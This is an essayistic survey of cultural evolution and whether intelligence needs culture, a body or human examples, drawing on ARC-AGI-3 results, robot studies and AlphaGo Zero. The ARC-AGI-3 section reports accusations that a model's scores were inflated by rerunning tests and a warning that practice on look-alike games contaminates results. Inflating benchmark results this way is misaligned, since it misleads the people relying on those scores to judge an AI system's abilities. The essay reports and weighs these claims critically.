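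Tasmania may have lost more. Rising seas cut it off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that over the next 8,000 years its people lost valuable skills and tools, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs. His explanation is that a small population has fewer chances to copy a difficult skill well. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. From one generation to the next, the average skill of N people changes by

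−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. Harder skills have a larger α. If β is 1, a skill with an α of 5 improves in any population of more than about 83 people, while one with an α of 8 needs about 1,670. A group of 500 would therefore get better at the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

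In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued that such models link population size to technology only under implausible conditions. In many foraging societies, for example, children learn mostly from their parents, not from the best craftsman in the whole population. Vaesen and his colleagues also argued that the models' predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. That evidence is mixed. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support the population hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted tool complexity better than population density did. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had more varied and complex tools in a sample of 40 farming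 and herding groups.

Henrich and others have replied that population size should be measured by the number of people who exchange ideas, which may be far larger than a single group. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because nobody recorded how many people belonged to such networks in the past. The dispute weakens Henrich's explanation of what happened in Tasmania. It has less bearing on whether people depend on skills passed down from earlier generations, because they could do so whatever the effect of population size.

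### Why copying is not enough

Boyd and colleagues explain why copying must do more than save people the effort of finding things out if it is to help a species. Suppose a good technique is worth 10 points and discovering it uses up 4, so people who learn alone end up with 6. Copying uses up none, but a copied technique may be out of date because the environment changes. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have just checked what works, so they score more than 6 and copying spreads. People then start copying other copiers, and more of what they learn is out of date. Copying stops spreading when it too yields only 6 on average, which is what everyone would have had if nobody had copied.

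Copying raises the average only if it helps people find better techniques. It can do this if people copy only when learning alone would be difficult, if they start from an improved design and improve it further, or if they copy whoever does best. Someone whose uncle's bow shoots further might copy its thickness, taper and binding. If only the binding matters, the new bow will still be better, even if neither of them knows why.

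Many useful practices seem to work without anyone understanding them. In the Fijian communities that Boyd and colleagues discuss, women avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. This protects them from toxins, but they give other reasons for avoiding the fish. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, describe the long process of soaking and toasting that removes cyanide from bitter manioc. Small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over the years but have no taste, so a cook who relied on her own judgement might stop too early.

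### Thinking skills as products of culture

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture gives people some of their ways of thinking as well as knowledge and tools. Reading is the clearest example. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so humans can hardly have evolved genes for reading, yet learning to read changes how the brain responds to marks on a page. Heyes calls such abilities cognitive gadgets, and she thinks they include imitating other people and understanding their minds.

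Heyes's argument about imitation, in Aeon's *How culture works with evolution to produce human cognition*, starts from the fact that you can feel your own face but not see it, and can see other people's faces but not feel them. If an inborn mechanism connected the look of an expression with the feel of it, we should be able to get better at copying expressions without a mirror. In experiments by Heyes and her colleagues, people improved only when they could see the results. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 babies several times in their first nine weeks and found no reliable sign of imitation, though defenders of newborn imitation disputed their analysis.

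These findings suggest that imitating faces takes experience, but the experience need not be cultural, since still water also reflects a face. The older signers in Nicaragua, who got better at reasoning about false beliefs as they learned more signs for mental states, are better evidence that culture can provide a way of thinking. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* takes a view similar to Heyes's, that an ape-like mind needed only small changes in things like attention, memory and tolerance of others before culture could build the rest. If that is right, individuals depend on culture for ways of thinking as well as information. But an ape raised in a human home acquires these abilities to a far lesser extent than a child does, so the small changes must matter a great deal.

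### The cognitive niche

Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, gives most weight to individual reasoning. He takes the term "cognitive niche" from John Tooby and Irven DeVore, who used it in 1987 for a way of life based on working out causes and effects. Humans can think of a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poisons, armour and speed over many generations, which is too slow to keep up.

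Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters smoked out a burrow, blocked its other exits and dug several holes without finding the animal. One man then tied a knot in a vine and pushed it down the burrow, twirling it so that the others could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo. Pinker says the hunters inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest. He also thinks long childhoods may serve as an apprenticeship. Hunter-gatherer men do not produce as much food as they eat until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32.

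The two sides therefore agree that people learn a great deal from one another, but disagree about how much of the improvement comes from understanding. One of Boyd and colleagues' own examples supports both sides. Hunters in West Greenland could not aim a gun from a kayak because the kayak veered off course when they stopped paddling. In 1824 a hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, but this failed. He then attached a wooden plate like a ship's rudder, which worked badly. Younger men copied him but were embarrassed by their crude rudders and hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work well. Hunters went on improving the design for fifty years. The crucial step was an accident, but Reimer had identified the problem and tested two solutions, one borrowed from European ships.

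### Experiments on groups and wheels

Laboratory experiments can compare groups that differ only in size. In 2013 Maxime Derex and three colleagues had 366 men play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. On each of 15 turns they made one or the other, and they could learn from what others in their group had made. In larger groups, the tools deteriorated less and improved more often, and the players were more likely to keep making both kinds.

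Part of this advantage comes from chance. If each player has a 10% chance of copying the net well, there is a 19% chance that at least one succeeds in a group of two, and an 81% chance in a group of sixteen. The other players can then learn from whoever succeeded. But the effect may depend on the task. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen reported in 2010 that people made no better paper aeroplanes after watching two or three earlier makers than after watching one.

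Derex, Boyd and two others (2019) then tested whether people can improve something without understanding it. Participants adjusted a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes, trying to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel speeds up more easily if the weights are near the axle, and the right imbalance can also give it a push at the start. Each participant had five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds.

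In 14 chains of five people, the wheels became much faster along each chain, but later participants were no better than the first at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In another 14 chains, participants also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels were no faster than those in the first 14. People who inherited a theory about one of the two principles tended to neglect the other.

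François Osiurak and colleagues, who study technical reasoning, replied with a partial replication in 2021. In their version, people's understanding improved along with the wheel. They concluded that reasoning about how objects work helps people acquire and improve technology, and that people can apply this reasoning to what others have made. The two results conflict, and neither experiment can show how people came to make harpoons. A wheel with four movable weights has few possible designs, so someone can improve it by keeping whatever works, but is much less likely to invent a harpoon that way.

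### What bees and chimpanzees can copy

In 2011, Boyd and colleagues wrote that there was no convincing example of another species gradually building up complex behaviour that individuals could not learn alone. Two studies from 2024 challenge part of this claim.

Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box containing sugar solution. To reach the solution, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then a red one, with no reward for the first step. Untrained colonies had access to the boxes for up to 24 days, and no bee opened one. The researchers then trained a few bees as demonstrators by temporarily adding a reward after the first step. Of 15 untrained bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator, five learned to open the box without ever getting that extra reward.

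Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar test with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and close the drawer. None managed it in three months. After the researchers trained one animal in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill.

Some animals can learn from others what they did not invent when they had the chance, and a bumblebee can do this with about a million neurons. But people designed the solutions and taught them to the demonstrators, and neither study shows animals making a series of discoveries and passing each one on. If this kind of copying is fairly common, it can't by itself explain why only humans have accumulated so much culture. The explanation may include language, more accurate copying or the kind of reasoning that Pinker emphasises.

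### Culture without teachers

Any theory that attributes human ability mostly to culture has to explain where culture came from. The creatures who began it had none to inherit, so some minds must be able to produce culture without first receiving it. Yudkowsky makes this point in his reply to Chollet for MIRI. He writes that humans didn't learn from aliens and that human civilisation "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play". Self-play is training in which a system improves by competing with copies of itself or setting tasks for them.

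This refutes the claim that culture must come from an earlier culture. It doesn't show that a mind could have general intelligence without culture, because the creatures who began culture may have been much less intelligent than we are. Richerson and Boyd describe our ape ancestor as highly intelligent but already moderately dependent on culture for its tools. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) likewise proposes that our capacity for culture evolved in steps as ape-like ancestors became hunter-gatherers. A little culture could have favoured slightly better learners, who could then maintain a little more culture, so that no creature ever had our intelligence without culture.

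Stone tools suggest that culture accumulated very slowly for most of its history. *The Acheulean handaxe* questions whether early humans learned to make handaxes entirely from one another, partly because technology began to change much faster after handaxes disappeared 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. If the skill was partly genetic, people may have made good tools for over a million years with less culture than archaeologists usually assume. But they invented very little in that time.

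But that self-teaching took a great many people. Chollet's essay, which Yudkowsky was answering, had argued that civilisation as a whole, not any individual, would create superhuman AI, in a process involving "countless humans, over timescales we can barely comprehend". That also describes how culture grew. More than 100 billion people have probably been born, and each could try something and pass it on. A forum post, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, compares culture to an evolutionary search that runs on many brains at once and never dies. So the fact that civilisation taught itself is poor evidence that one person could have done the same.

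Yudkowsky doubts that combining many brains adds much ability. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently because speech is a slow way to share thoughts. That may be true of people working on one problem at the same time. But Kasparov had studied the games of earlier masters, so the match is weak evidence of how much people gain by building on earlier generations' work.

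### Could someone do it alone?

A discussion under Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a post about how quickly AI might surpass humans, dealt with the same problem. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks human intelligence comes mainly from a fairly simple learning algorithm in the brain's cortex. He pointed out that a single brain design had produced farming, science and rockets, though it evolved for none of them. He also argued that scientists who fully understood the cortex could build simulations that did everything it does.

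A commenter objected that a brain is useless for such things without perhaps five to fifteen years of training by adults. Byrnes replied that bright, energetic people don't need anyone to push them through school, because they can teach themselves mathematics or engineering from a library or the internet. The commenter answered that a library is full of other people's work, and that he knew of brilliant people with little schooling but no brilliant feral children.

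The commenter was right about libraries, but feral children are poor evidence because they have usually lost care and protection as well as culture. Byrnes gave a better example, the deaf children of Nicaragua, who created a language without an existing one to copy. Language may originally have taken centuries or millennia to develop, as the commenter thought, but the Nicaraguan children show that a group can create one much faster if their brains are already adapted for it, though not that a group could invent algebra that way.

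Byrnes accepted that a simulated brain would need a suitable environment, but he didn't expect that to be hard to provide. He suggested one with free access to the whole internet, especially YouTube. His learner would have no school, but it would have access to more human culture than any child in history. So the exchange didn't test whether his algorithm could work without culture, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so ethically with a human brain.

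### Groups, individuals and other minds

There is very strong evidence that human groups owe their achievements to accumulated culture. The Polar Inuit could not rebuild a kayak from memory, and no one person could rebuild an industrial economy. It is less clear how far each individual's abilities depend on culture. People need it for reading and exact counting, and probably for some reasoning about other minds. Yet in Reimer's experiments and the case of the knotted vine, individuals went beyond what they had inherited, though they had a head start. Inventing is hard even for people who learn easily. The psychologist Legare notes that young children are much better at imitating than at innovating. Few five-year-olds think of bending a pipe cleaner into a hook to lift a bucket out of a tube, but most can do it once shown how.

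*Cultural Evolution* (2015) holds that even the most intelligent individual could not devise alone what cumulative culture produces. The evidence supports this for human brains and lifespans, but it doesn't directly show what other kinds of mind need, such as learners that are much faster or live much longer.

Natural selection can accumulate good designs, as culture does, but without anyone teaching anyone else. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, accept that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals without cultural learning. A weaver bird's nest, for example, owes much of its design to genes that natural selection improved over many generations. Culture works much faster, and genes alone have never produced abilities as broad as ours. But a single mind that could run enough trials and remember the results might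 also be able to build up a stock of good designs without being taught.

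## Artificial systems without bodies

A language model has no body in the ordinary sense. It starts as a neural network whose connections have random strengths. Its developers split an enormous amount of text into pieces, each a word or part of a word, and have the network estimate how likely each possible piece is to come next. After "the glass fell off the table and", an untrained network with 100,000 possible pieces might give "broke" a chance of about one in 100,000. A training program then adjusts the connections to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of pieces. To keep improving, the network has to learn grammar and a good deal about things such as glasses and tables. In later stages, developers reward answers that people prefer and solutions that a computer can verify, such as working programs. This has taught recent models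 to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. After training, the connections normally stay fixed, so whatever a model works out during a conversation or a game lasts only while it remains in the record the model is working from.

Earlier programs without bodies were too narrow to count against the claim that intelligence needs a body. A chess program could only play chess, and the expert systems of the 1980s broke down outside their specialities, much as Dreyfus would have expected. A language model can draft a contract, find a mistake in a proof and explain a joke, although it has never touched anything. It runs on physical computers, but it doesn't use them to feel or move around its surroundings. If such a system has general intelligence, then not every intelligence needs a body. Anyone who thinks every intelligence does need one must deny either that the models are generally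 intelligent or that they do without bodies.

### Learning unfamiliar games

A model that has read most of the internet may do well on a test because it has read something similar. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to make this difficult. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games invented for the purpose. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, rules or goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They require only basic ideas about the world, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, and random play almost never gets past the introductory level.

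The games don't advance until the player moves, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes. They therefore leave out much of what bodies are good at, such as catching a ball. A high score can show that a system without a body can learn something new, but not that it could learn a physical skill such as juggling.

The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one, but a typical person might fail several. A model can finish a game and still score badly because each level is scored against a human baseline, which is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level, and one that takes 100 gets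 1%.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By 24 July, its successor had scored 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

Astra played the same kinds of game with the same moves in two harnesses, but its memory differed between them. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories to make room, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize tested both with different amounts of reasoning.

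| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that many reports gave for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in the same harness,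 which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter is at least as informative about whether intelligence needs a body. A person playing one of these games remembers why she made her last move without writing it down. The adapter gives Astra something similar, but no body or extra contact with the game.

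With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it can't have been trying everything. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games. But Astra cost much more than people did. Its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while ARC Prize had paid people about $13 per attempt plus a small bonus for each game they solved.

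People and models also seem to learn the games in somewhat different ways. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games. They compared 144 successful attempts by people with 119 by language models in three specially designed harnesses. Both groups used analogies. One person took an object for a pipe like those in the Mario games, and one model compared its game to peg solitaire. But half of the human records contained a rough description of a rule, such as that an enemy follows the player, compared with 14% of the model records. One model instead listed the five rows on an enemy's patrol route and worked out how long a round trip took. People also explored more often without a definite hypothesis.

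Some of this may be a difference in style, since people talking while they play will probably be vaguer than a program that keeps notes. Another language model did much of the classification, though Liu and colleagues checked samples of its work. People recognised a rule before seeing it operate in 4% of cases, and models did so in 7% to 11%, depending on the system. This gives little support to the idea that people have a bodily feel for such games that models lack.

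### Who denies that this is general intelligence

When Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on it as the first artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize's president said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the test. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more open-ended.

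Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another criticism. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes to get the highest score. One sign was that a draft of the announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both figures, the first for the maximum setting and the second for the high setting. OpenAI did publicise the best of six scores, but the worst was 96.7%, so the choice makes little difference here, though it would matter more on a test where scores varied widely.

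A more serious worry is that a model may have practised on similar games. The foundation warned in *ARC-AGI-3* that a company could generate huge numbers of them and train a model on them, so that the real ones would no longer be unfamiliar. It believes something like this happened with the two earlier tests, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on puzzles written as grids of numbers, for instance, the model correctly referred to the colours that the numbers stand for, though nobody had told it the colour code. The foundation keeps most of the new games secret and made them different from the public ones, which makes practice less useful, but outsiders can't easily find out how much practice Astra had.

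Results on this test are also weak evidence of broad ability. Live Science notes that Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a combined index of other tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, and fell in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked the Google model first on a newer version of that index. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on four of the nine tests, including one of scientific work, but did not lead in coding or office work.

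This unevenness doesn't show that the models lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we should expect a system unlike us to fail at some things we find obvious, and that such failures alone prove little. They also argue that a high score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not show ability at other kinds. By that standard, ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a system without a body can learn new rules efficiently, but the evidence that its abilities are broad has to come from the variety of other things the same models do, nearly all of which a person could do at a desk.

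### Concepts, rooms and robots

If a body contributes something that text can't, language models should differ from people most where bodily experience matters most. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing models' ratings of 4,442 words with ratings from two earlier surveys of 829 and 3,500 people. Some ratings, such as how pleasant a thing is, had little to do with the senses. Others measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, such as smell, or by moving a particular part of the body, such as the feet. Models agreed with people most on the first kind, less on the senses and least on movement.

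Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. GPT-4 and Gemini matched people more closely on features related to vision. They were also newer and more capable in general, which could explain some of the improvement but less easily explains why it was concentrated in vision.

Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) got a result that fits less well. They asked models to rate how similar various colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations were. The ratings correlated with people's judgements for all six kinds of sensation tested, and the colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel, in which red shades into orange and violet shades back into red. GPT-4's training on images did not specifically improve its judgements about vision. Text evidently contains a lot of information about how things look and sound. The blind adults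 in Kim, Elli and Bedny's study knew relatively little about the colours of animals, but a language model has been trained on more sentences about colour than any person has heard or read.

Xu's results support the idea that humanlike concepts require a humanlike body, but they have less bearing on whether intelligence requires one. A system could misjudge how much dancing involves the torso and still be able to plan a dance festival.

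Finding one's way around a room is closer to a practical ability. In *Thinking in Space* (2025), Jihan Yang and colleagues showed models videos of real indoor spaces and asked more than 5,000 questions, such as which of several objects was nearest to the stove, or which way to turn on the way from the door to the bed. People scored about 79% on average, and the best model was about 33 points behind. The gap was much smaller for estimating sizes and distances in metres, which people also find hard. Asking the models to reason step by step in words did not help overall, but having one model first sketch a simple map of the room raised its accuracy on questions about which object was nearer from 46% to 56%. So at least some of the difficulty was in putting together what the model had already seen, and it improved without moving around. These models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor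 guide to what current ones can do.

In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Callum Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs, had language models direct a robot vacuum cleaner through the tasks involved in delivering butter in an office. A model had to work out which package was likely to contain the butter, notice that the person who wanted it had moved, and wait until someone had picked it up. The robot controlled its wheels and basic steering automatically. The best model scored 40%, while people who operated the same robot remotely averaged 95%. The models had most trouble planning routes with several stages and understanding what people wanted. A model with extra training in reasoning about the physical world did no better.

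The people in this experiment didn't use their own bodies to find the butter, but they had spent years moving around rooms like that one. Their advantage could come from that experience, from a brain that evolved to navigate, or just from being better at this kind of planning than the models of 2025. As in most comparisons between people and machines, the two differ in several ways at once.

Robot developers can vary the training itself. In 2025 the American robotics company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model first trained on text and images and then trained to control robots with arms and wheels. The training included about 400 hours of recordings from such robots in roughly 100 homes, recordings from other kinds of robot, and more material from the web. The model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though not reliably. When the researchers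 left out the web material, it got worse mainly at identifying unfamiliar kinds of object, and when they left out the recordings from other kinds of robot, it got worse at everything they tested.

So training on text and pictures helped the robot recognise a spatula, but it needed recorded movement to learn to handle one. The movements could come from another machine, even one with a different shape. They can also be simulated. In 2019 OpenAI trained a program entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, while an ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn. The program could then do this with a real hand, though it often dropped the cube and completed the hardest scrambles only about one time in five.

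### Borrowed bodies

One objection is that a language model may have no body, but it learns from text written by people who had bodies. People could write that water is heavy, for example, because someone had lifted it. On this view, a model does not show that intelligence can do without bodies, because it draws on the bodily experience of millions of people.

This is true, but it changes the claim. Someone who says that a mind needs a body usually means a body of its own, while the objection requires only that there were bodies somewhere in the mind's history. Nearly every machine meets that requirement, because its engineers have bodies. If that were enough, no machine built by people could count against the claim.

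The objection can be tested if it claims that general intelligence requires information that only creatures with bodies can collect. Developers could train two models on equal amounts of data, with every description of the physical world removed from one set, leaving mathematics, computer programs and the like. If the objection is right, the model trained on the filtered set should be much worse at learning new tasks, including tasks that have nothing to do with physics. If it learned them just as well, that would count against the objection. ARC-AGI-3 would not be a fair test, since players of its games are expected to know that things fall and bounce. The filtering would also be imperfect, because mathematicians write about "falling" sequences and "large" numbers. A system that became generally capable without any human data would be stronger evidence against the objection.

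A stronger version of the claim is that models can only repeat what people with bodies have already worked out. Astra's play in the secret ARC-AGI-3 games is already evidence against this. Astra had no written rules to read, so it had to discover them by acting and seeing what happened. It may well have got the idea that objects fall from people. But it found out for itself which objects fell in a particular game and what to do about it, unless it had practised on games so similar that there was little left to find out. A child also learns with the help of things she got from others, such as an inherited readiness to see objects and the word "gravity" from her teachers.

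### Screens and tools

Most current models can take in images, and many can search the web, run programs and operate a computer. In ARC-AGI-3, a model receives a grid, acts on it and receives the result. Perhaps these abilities amount to a partial body.

A model playing ARC-AGI-3 counts as embodied under the loose definition that Fellous and colleagues use, which requires a two-way connection with an environment but not a physical body. But they add that an embodied system generally has a shape with physical constraints, has to cope with delays between sensing and acting, and keeps its identity through time. The model has hardly any of these features. It has no shape, the game waits however long the model takes to move, and even its memory of the previous turn depends on the harness.

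A better version of this objection is that intelligence requires interaction, whether or not a body provides it. Some evidence supports this. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that have only learned to predict text, and do not reason before answering, still do poorly on the much simpler first ARC-AGI test. The models that do well have also learned by trying to solve problems and finding out whether they succeeded. Ma and Narayanan, who think that grounding is necessary but a body is not, cite experiments in which models improved when they could use tools. Both findings concern the benefits of feedback, which the mathematics of learning already gave reason to expect. A program that checks answers can provide that feedback.

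A system that learned just as widely from a fixed collection of text, without ever acting or getting feedback on its answers, would be evidence against the need for interaction, but no such system is known. Whether a physical body is needed is a separate question, because the feedback Astra gets in these games is not physical. The two harnesses also show that a system's score can rise from 62.7% to 99.9% while its contact with its environment stays the same.

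### Competence and understanding

The last objection is that the models do well without understanding what they are doing. It can mean two different things.

The objection may mean that the models' success is shallow and will not survive a change in the task. In early 2026 this prediction looked fairly good. The foundation describes a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's results on secret games, without a harness built for them, are evidence against the prediction. Liu and colleagues suggest a harder test, using games whose rules contradict what players expect. If unsupported objects rose and walls attracted the player, someone relying on familiar patterns would keep making the same mistakes. The objection would gain support if people adapted to such games and models did not, but it would be hard to maintain if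 models adapted as quickly as people.

The objection may instead mean that understanding is more than any ability, as Searle believed. No score could then count against the objection, as with the octopus on the telegraph cable. It may be right about consciousness or meaning, but general intelligence as defined here is an ability to acquire and use skills. A machine that can do everything a person who understands can do, including learn new skills, has general intelligence in this sense, even if it lacks something else.

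### What is left of the claim

Dreyfus argued that a system without bodily needs and skills could not pick out what matters in an unfamiliar situation. The ARC-AGI-3 games are unfamiliar situations of a limited kind, and Astra found what mattered in them with fewer actions than most of the people who completed them. A system very probably does not always need a body of its own to learn what matters in an unfamiliar situation.

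The claim that general intelligence requires a body is harder to defend than it was a few years ago, but nobody has refuted it. Refuting it would take an agreed example of a general intelligence without a body, and people still reasonably disagree about whether the models are broad and reliable enough to count. A defender can also insist that general intelligence must include physical skills, but needing a body to act on things is a much weaker requirement than needing one to think.

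Several narrower claims remain plausible. Physical skill seems to require experience of movement, although recordings from other robots or a good simulation can supply much of it. Human concepts probably get some of their content from human bodies, as Xu's ratings suggest. Perhaps, too, only creatures with bodies could have produced the information in the models' training text.

A body might also make it possible to learn from less data. A child has usually heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while large language models train on trillions. Children can connect many of those words with things they see and touch, which ought to help. But children who are blind from birth learn to talk without needing vastly more speech than other children, and so do many children who have never walked. Much of the difference must therefore come from something other than sight or walking.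 It could come from touch and hearing, from conversation with people who respond to the child, or from a brain that evolution had already prepared for language. Until researchers separate these possibilities, the difference is only weak evidence that bodies are the reason children can learn language from so few words.

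## Artificial systems without human examples or a childhood

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It is still the clearest example of a machine that became extremely good at something hard without copying anyone.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned to play. Its neural network starts with random connection strengths. Given a position, the network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations. This search exposes some of the network's mistakes, so it usually selects a better move than the network would alone. The program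 plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search results, and its estimates of the winner closer to the actual outcome. The improved network makes later searches better, and those searches are used to train it further.

In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, more than a person playing ten games a day could play in 1,300 years. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

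Silver and his team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but within a day the self-taught program was beating it. That comparison shows that self-play works better than imitation alone. AlphaGo Master is a fairer test of whether human examples help, because it learned from human games and then practised against itself. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also used features that people had designed, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games, but AlphaGo Zero evidently did not need those games to surpass Master.

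AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professional Go players use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It learned about ladders, chains of captures that can run right across the board, only late in its training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

### From Go to general reasoning

Yudkowsky thought the result mattered well beyond Go. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he admitted that AlphaGo had improved faster than he would have predicted. In his reply to Chollet, also for MIRI, he argued that human skill at Go is a good example of cumulative culture, since even the most talented person would lose to a professional if they had to reinvent the game alone. Yet a program that taught itself surpassed the whole tradition in three days. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and the more general problems that people solve,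 and therefore no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not similarly surpass the human understanding of how to reason and do science. He accepted that someone might find a counterargument.

Go has fixed rules, so the program can work out exactly what position any move leads to, and it can score every finished game easily and without error. Someone drafting a law can't calculate its exact effects or replay a country's history 4.9 million times, and people would disagree about which versions had gone well.

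In a related objection, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) denied in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that the program had started as a blank slate. Its designers supplied the rules, the method of scoring, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. They also built in the search, which raised the fully trained program's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about three games in four. Marcus concluded that the program's success might extend to other two-player games in which nothing is hidden or left to chance, but perhaps no further.

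*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied one method to chess, shogi and Go. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched those results without being given the rules, by learning to predict the consequences of its moves. It still had a built-in search procedure and a clear score, and it had to be trained separately for each game.

Marcus had also mentioned Diplomacy, a game in which up to seven players form and break alliances. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and three colleagues at Facebook trained programs to play a version without conversation, using only self-play. Their program was better than people at a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game it arrived at a way of playing that did not fit with players that had learned from human games. Similarly, a driver who had practised only with copies of herself might drive superbly on the left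 in a country where everyone drives on the right. Nobody can work out a convention like that alone, so a machine has to learn some things from people if it deals with them, though it might not need to otherwise.

Self-play can also leave a program with weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a very strong Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. Their opponent eventually won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. It won by getting KataGo to encircle a group of stones in a way that KataGo misjudged. A strong human amateur then learned to use the same trick. Copies of one player share the same weaknesses, so they may never exploit them in each other. Players with different habits would be more likely to find those weaknesses, which is one advantage a culture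 has over a single mind practising alone.

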